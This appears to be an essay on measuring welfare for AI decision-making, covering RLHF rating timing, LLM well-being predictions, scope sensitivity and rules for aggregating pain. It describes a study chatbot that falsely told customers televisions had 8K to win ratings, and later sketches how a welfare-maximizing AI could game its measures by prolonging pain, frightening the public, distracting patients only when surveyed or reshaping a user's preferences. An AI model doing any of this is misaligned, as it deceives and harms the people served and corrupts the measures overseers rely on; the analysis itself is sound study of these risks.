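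Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. People usually give these ratings right after the conversation. A woman who asks which television to buy rates the advice before she has watched anything on it, so her rating is partly a forecast.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They set up an imaginary shop where the chatbot could see the features of three products but the customers could not. Another language model played the customers during training. As training went on, the customers' satisfaction rose, but they got less and less of what they needed. In one example, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer had asked for.

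The alternative they propose shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The two methods estimate different things:

- immediate rating: the expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation
- hindsight rating: the expected benefit, given the simulated outcome

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic. That won't raise the hindsight rating, even if the simulation is inaccurate, provided the simulation ignores what the chatbot told her.

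Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, talked to one chatbot and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. The benefit score is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
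|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An aggregator that used the immediate ratings would score the chatbots as equally good. This is strong evidence against relying on ratings that people give before they know the consequences.

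But participants in this study gained hindsight by learning a fact, and none of them used a television at home. A buyer who learns that hers lacks 8K may give it a low rating even if she would never notice the difference while watching. Her rating could then be more sensitive to resolution than her experience would be, which is the mistake Hsee and Zhang found in people who compare options. To learn about her experience, someone would have to ask her again after a few months of watching.

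### What models learn from writing about feelings

Much of what people write about their feelings is memory, prediction or fiction, and little of it is written as the feelings happen. Even so, language models can predict people's reported well-being to some extent.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, asked six models to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories from their survey profiles. The people had placed their households on a ten-step income ladder. Their actual satisfaction rose by 0.217 points per step, while the models' predictions rose by between 0.239 and 0.284. The models therefore overstated how sensitive satisfaction is to income by 10 to 31 percent, a much smaller error than forecasters made in the experiments with prizes.

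The models were worse at predicting how much people differ. Among people on the same income step, the standard deviation of satisfaction averaged 2.17 points in the survey but only 0.86 to 1.64 in the predictions. Predictions with too little spread could hide the people who most need help. If ratings followed a bell curve around 7, a standard deviation of 2.17 would put about one person in 30 at 3 or below, while Claude Sonnet 5's 0.90 would put fewer than one in 100,000 there. Real ratings don't follow a bell curve exactly, but Powdthavee found that the models often misjudged how common very low satisfaction was. They did broadly identify the income groups where it was concentrated.

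In a further experiment, he changed only the income in 2,000 of the profiles, and Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose strongly with income. A ministry could use such predictions to estimate what a cash grant would do for people's happiness. That would be risky, because the predictions may reflect a correlation between income and happiness rather than an effect of money. The model's accuracy may also vary by place, as *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found for four older models tested on 64,000 people.

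In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans pairs of life stories that varied in income, age at death and other details, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time, a correlation of .22. The correlation between a person's choice and the model's was .33, or .36 when the model reasoned first.

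The model's answers were steadier than people's, so this doesn't mean it has more information about people than they have about themselves. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later chose the same story only 74 percent of the time. After allowing for such noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the life most people really preferred in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

The model was less reliable about how much a longer life is worth. When it answered directly, it gave length of life, relative to income, about 1.4 times as much weight as people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, this rose to about 2.3 times, even though reasoning improved its predictions of which life people would choose.

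A model that matches these choices has learned decision utility. It could help a ministry find out what people want, but it would also reproduce the mistakes behind those wants. If tenants overestimate how much they will enjoy a view, a model that predicts their choices well will overvalue the view too.

### Do language models respond to scope?

Some language models respond to numbers of victims about as weakly as people do. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, gave 16 models an imaginary $5 and asked how much they would donate. They gave an average of $3.29 when one person needed help and $2.38 when three million did. A single child with a full description received $3.60, and a group of eight received $3.59.

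These results are weaker evidence of a mistake than they seem. Five dollars may buy as much food in a large famine as in a small one, so a donor who values every life equally could give the same to both. Equal donations are a mistake only if the money would help more people in the larger group.

The models also differed widely. Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to a named child and $3.18 to victims described by statistics, while GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 and $3.95. Asking the models to think step by step widened the average gap in the named child's favour from 17 to 42 cents, while asking them to think about lives saved per dollar removed it. An instruction's wording can therefore change how an AI treats large numbers, even when the instruction doesn't mention any particular victim.

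*Utility Engineering* (2025) used a more direct method, which was to make models choose between pairs of outcomes and fit a utility to each outcome. For growing amounts of the same thing, the utilities followed a logarithmic curve:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

On this curve, saving 10,000 lives instead of 5,000 adds no more value than saving two instead of one. Suppose an AI that maximizes expected utility can either save 400 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100 or 1,000. The gamble saves 550 people on average, but on this curve it is worth the same as saving 316 for certain, so the AI would save the 400. Unlike the logarithmic curve for income, this curve makes a person's life count for less because other people are also in danger.

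Newer models can show something similar. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3.5 9B has fitted utilities of −2.16 for saving one cockroach, 2.27 for saving two humans and 2.91 for saving 60. The increase from two humans to 60 is about a seventh of the increase from one cockroach to two humans. The paper also reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour, so a curve fitted to a model's stated preferences may not predict what it will do.

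Many tests would miss this problem because they check only whether larger amounts get more weight, not how much more. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model gives harm to many animals priority over harm to fewer, and a model with a logarithmic curve could pass that test.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) ran tests of this kind on six models, which advised a household on whether to vote for a tax that would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the policy in all 600 answers in one round, even when the tax was 3,000 dollars a year for a family with an income of 75,000 dollars. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test that could be scored. They recommended the policy less often as the tax rose, and on the study's main measure neither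 valued cleaner water across a whole region less than cleaner water in the local area inside it. A second estimate put Claude Sonnet 5's value for the region somewhat below its value for the local area for two of the three improvements in water quality, but that difference could be due to chance.

They could pass without valuing the region much more highly. For the remaining improvement, the second estimate implied that Claude Sonnet 5 would advise the household to pay up to $1,155 a year for its local area and $1,463 for a region about 25 times larger. People in the original survey averaged $316 and $300. A household may reasonably care most about the water near its home, so this can be good advice. But an aggregator that used $1,463 as the total value of the cleaner water to everyone in the region would leave out nearly all of them.

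Alexander and Kling point out that such tests show whether answers are coherent, not whether they are correct. The two newest models' values were about four and six times as high as people's.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's models to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what she wants now. It warns that products designed to hold people's attention can fail to serve their long-term interests, so the time someone spends with a chatbot would be poor evidence of her welfare. It accepts reliance on the model if the user would endorse that reliance on reflection, a standard close to an informed desire theory.

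OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* puts more emphasis on choice, saying that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The *Model Spec* (2025) also includes defaults that users or developers can override.

These principles are sensible for a conversation with one person, who can say what matters to her and ignore bad advice. But an aggregator needs a rule for comparing her ten minutes of pain with someone else's hour, and the principles don't provide one.

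### Four rules

Each rule below gives the total harm an option would prevent, and the aggregator chooses the option with the larger total. As before, pₛ is the probability of outcome s, and the sums run over people and outcomes.

| Rule | Total | What the aggregator uses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Σᵢ Σₛ pₛ ∫ fᵢₛ(t) dt | f: how bad people expect each moment to feel |
| Retrospective ratings | Σᵢ Σₛ pₛ rᵢₛ | r: one rating of the whole episode, given afterwards |
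| Summed feelings | Σᵢ Σₛ pₛ ∫ hᵢₛ(t) dt | h: how bad each moment feels, as measured at the time |
| Informed forecasts | Σᵢ Σₛ pₛ ∫ gᵢₛ(t) dt | g: how bad people expect each moment to feel once they have seen experiencers' reports |

The rule that sums feelings also depends on a prediction, because nobody can measure a pain that hasn't happened yet. The aggregator has to assume that future patients will feel roughly as earlier ones did.

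Two invented cases show how far the rules can diverge. In the first, a hospital can spare one group of 1,000 people ten minutes of pain at strength 6, or another group of 1,000 an hour of pain at strength 5. In the second, a health service can spare one person ten years of either a disability or chronic pain. The public expects the disability to lower happiness by 5 points throughout and the chronic pain to lower it by 3. Patients' measured loss from the disability is 2 points in the first year and 0.5 in each later year, while their loss from chronic pain is 2.5 points throughout.

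| Rule | 10 minutes at 6 | 60 minutes at 5 | Disability | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 60,000 | 300,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Retrospective ratings | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Summed feelings | 60,000 | 300,000 | 6.5 | 25 |
| Informed forecasts | 60,000 | 300,000 | 6.5 to 50 | 25 to 30 |

The hospital totals are in pain-minutes and the health service totals are in point-years, except for the retrospective ratings, which have no unit of time. The table assumes that forecasters correctly predict the strength of the two short pains and that retrospective ratings follow the peak-end rule.

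### Ten minutes or an hour

In the hospital, only retrospective ratings favour preventing the shorter pain. They would do so even if the milder pain lasted all day, because the total doesn't include how long it lasts. Multiplying each rating by the episode's length corrects the mistake here, since both pains are constant.

Under the other rules, preventing the hour of pain is better by a wide margin. Forecasts would reverse this only if people expected the short pain to be more than six times as strong as the long one. An error that large is unlikely when the true strengths are 6 and 5, so whether the aggregator uses forecasts or reports matters much less than whether it takes duration into account.

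The same check works for the number of people and the probability of success. If only 250 people faced the hour of pain, preventing it would still spare 75,000 pain-minutes, compared with 60,000. The expected total is the same if 1,000 people face it but the treatment has only a 25 percent chance of working for each of them.

Someone could still choose to prevent the stronger pain because they believe severe suffering deserves extra weight. The function v from the theorem about total utility can represent that belief, but to reverse the ranking, it would have to count a minute at 6 more than six times as much as a minute at 5. Anyone who believes a minute at 6 should count that much more can say so, and others can challenge them. Retrospective ratings would also reverse the ranking, but without anyone having made that judgement.

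### Disability or chronic pain

The health service faces a different problem. Everyone agrees that both conditions last ten years, but the rules give different ratings for how people will feel during those years. The disability is 1.7 times as bad as the pain when the AI uses forecasts, but the pain is 3.8 times as bad as the disability when it sums feelings. Counting years and patients carefully can't correct such a large error in the ratings.

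The measured ratings could also be wrong, for example if disabled patients have lowered their standards for a good day. For the disability to be the worse outcome, the true loss would have to exceed 2.56 points in each year after the first, so the ratings would have to understate it by more than two points. A shift that large is possible, and the health service could check for it by asking patients to rate other circumstances, as Loewenstein and Ubel did.

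Retrospective ratings also put chronic pain ahead here, but mostly by luck. The chronic pain would still be rated 2.5 if it lasted five years instead of ten. The ranking would change if patients remembered the disability as badly as some former colostomy patients remember living with a colostomy.

Informed forecasts depend on how far people change their minds. Suppose forecasters move a fraction m of the way from their original predictions to the patients' reports. The totals are then

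disability = 50 − 43.5m

chronic pain = 30 − 5m

The pain ranks as the worse condition once m exceeds 20/38.5, or about 52 percent. A leaflet that moved people 40 percent of the way would greatly improve their forecasts but still leave the ranking wrong.

People may resist the evidence because they don't believe the reports, or because they believe them but still think that losing an ability is bad apart from how it feels. The aggregator should measure that extra loss separately, because someone who believes patients feel nearly normal but answers "5" is no longer forecasting how patients feel. In this example, the extra loss would have to be worth more than 1.85 points a year to put the disability first.

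### Raising the score without helping anyone

An AI that tries to maximize a measure of welfare has a reason to look for ways to raise the measured value, and each rule gives it different opportunities to do so.

An AI that learns from retrospective ratings can improve its score by making pain last longer. Suppose a hospital's AI adds five minutes at strength 2 to the end of each ten-minute pain at strength 6. The peak-end rating, which averages the worst and final moments, falls from 6 to 4, but each patient's total pain, measured as strength times minutes, rises from 60 to 70 pain-minutes. For 1,000 patients, the score improves by 2,000 points while total pain grows by 10,000 pain-minutes. A better memory might be worth the extra pain to some patients, but the AI would add it even for patients who never thought about the procedure again.

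Using forecasts rewards an AI for changing what people expect, as the chatbot did in the imaginary shop. An AI could also do this by frightening people. If a campaign convinced the public that chronic pain takes away 6 points a year, the total for pain would rise from 30 to 60 and pass the disability's 50. The health service would then fund the programme that does more good, but a similar campaign about the disability could just as easily have prevented this.

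Summed feelings are harder to manipulate if the record is complete, but real records are samples. Suppose a phone asks a man with chronic pain how he feels five times a day, and an AI distracts him for the ten minutes around each question, lowering his pain from 2.5 to 1. His recorded average would be 1, while his true average over 16 waking hours would be about 2.4. Distraction that relieved his pain all day would be a real benefit, but here the relief comes only when he is being measured. Asking at unpredictable times would help, as long as the AI could not see the schedule.

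An AI can also steer attention away from magnitude. Suppose it runs a bonus scheme and can pay each worker 100 or 1,000 dollars. If it asks workers how they feel right after paying them and hides what others received, the larger bonus may raise their ratings by only 0.6 points, as in the invented lottery. The AI could then pay everyone 100 dollars and report that they are nearly as happy as they would be with 1,000. Ratings collected until the rent was due would show more of the loss, so an AI that controls the survey has a reason to end it early.

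Whoever chooses the information that forecasters see can skew their forecasts. The disabled patients' average loss is 6.5 points over ten years, but some will have adapted less than others. If the AI showed forecasters only patients who lost 3 points every year, and the forecasters believed them, the disability would score 30 and again rank above the pain at 25, even though every report was genuine. Someone with no stake in the result would have to choose the sample, and should include both people who did badly and people who did well.

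Simulated hindsight has a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues' method removes the incentive to mislead customers because the simulated outcome does not depend on the conversation. But if a developer also trained the simulator to produce outcomes that people rate highly, that training would reward misleading simulations.

### Changing what people want

An AI may also change what people value rather than how they answer. Suppose Priya values an evening class at 8 and an evening of short videos at 3. After a year of an AI's suggestions, she values the class at 2 and the videos at 9. If the AI maximizes value as she rates it at the time, its score for her best evening rises from 8 to 9 because it changed her preferences.

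If the AI judged by her original values, it would score the videos at only 3 and have no reason to change her. But by the same standard, a teacher whose pupil came to love opera would have done something wrong. Measuring her feelings doesn't settle the matter either, because she may really enjoy the videos more than she ever enjoyed the class.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. A reward function specifies how much a person values each outcome, and in this framework the AI's actions can change it. The same event can therefore be good by a person's earlier values and bad by her later ones. The paper compares eight definitions of what the AI should aim for. Each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical.

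*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, whether the AI serves one person or adds up the preferences of many. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this argument, claiming that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. If an AI's only goal is to satisfy the preferences people express, you can't tell from its score whether it respected Priya's wishes or replaced them.

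Banning all influence would also rule out informed forecasts. An AI that tells a patient how other people adapted to a disability may change what she wants, which is often the reason for telling her. She can at least check this against the patients' own reports, and she knows that the AI is trying to inform her. Priya had neither protection, because each suggestion was only for the next video.
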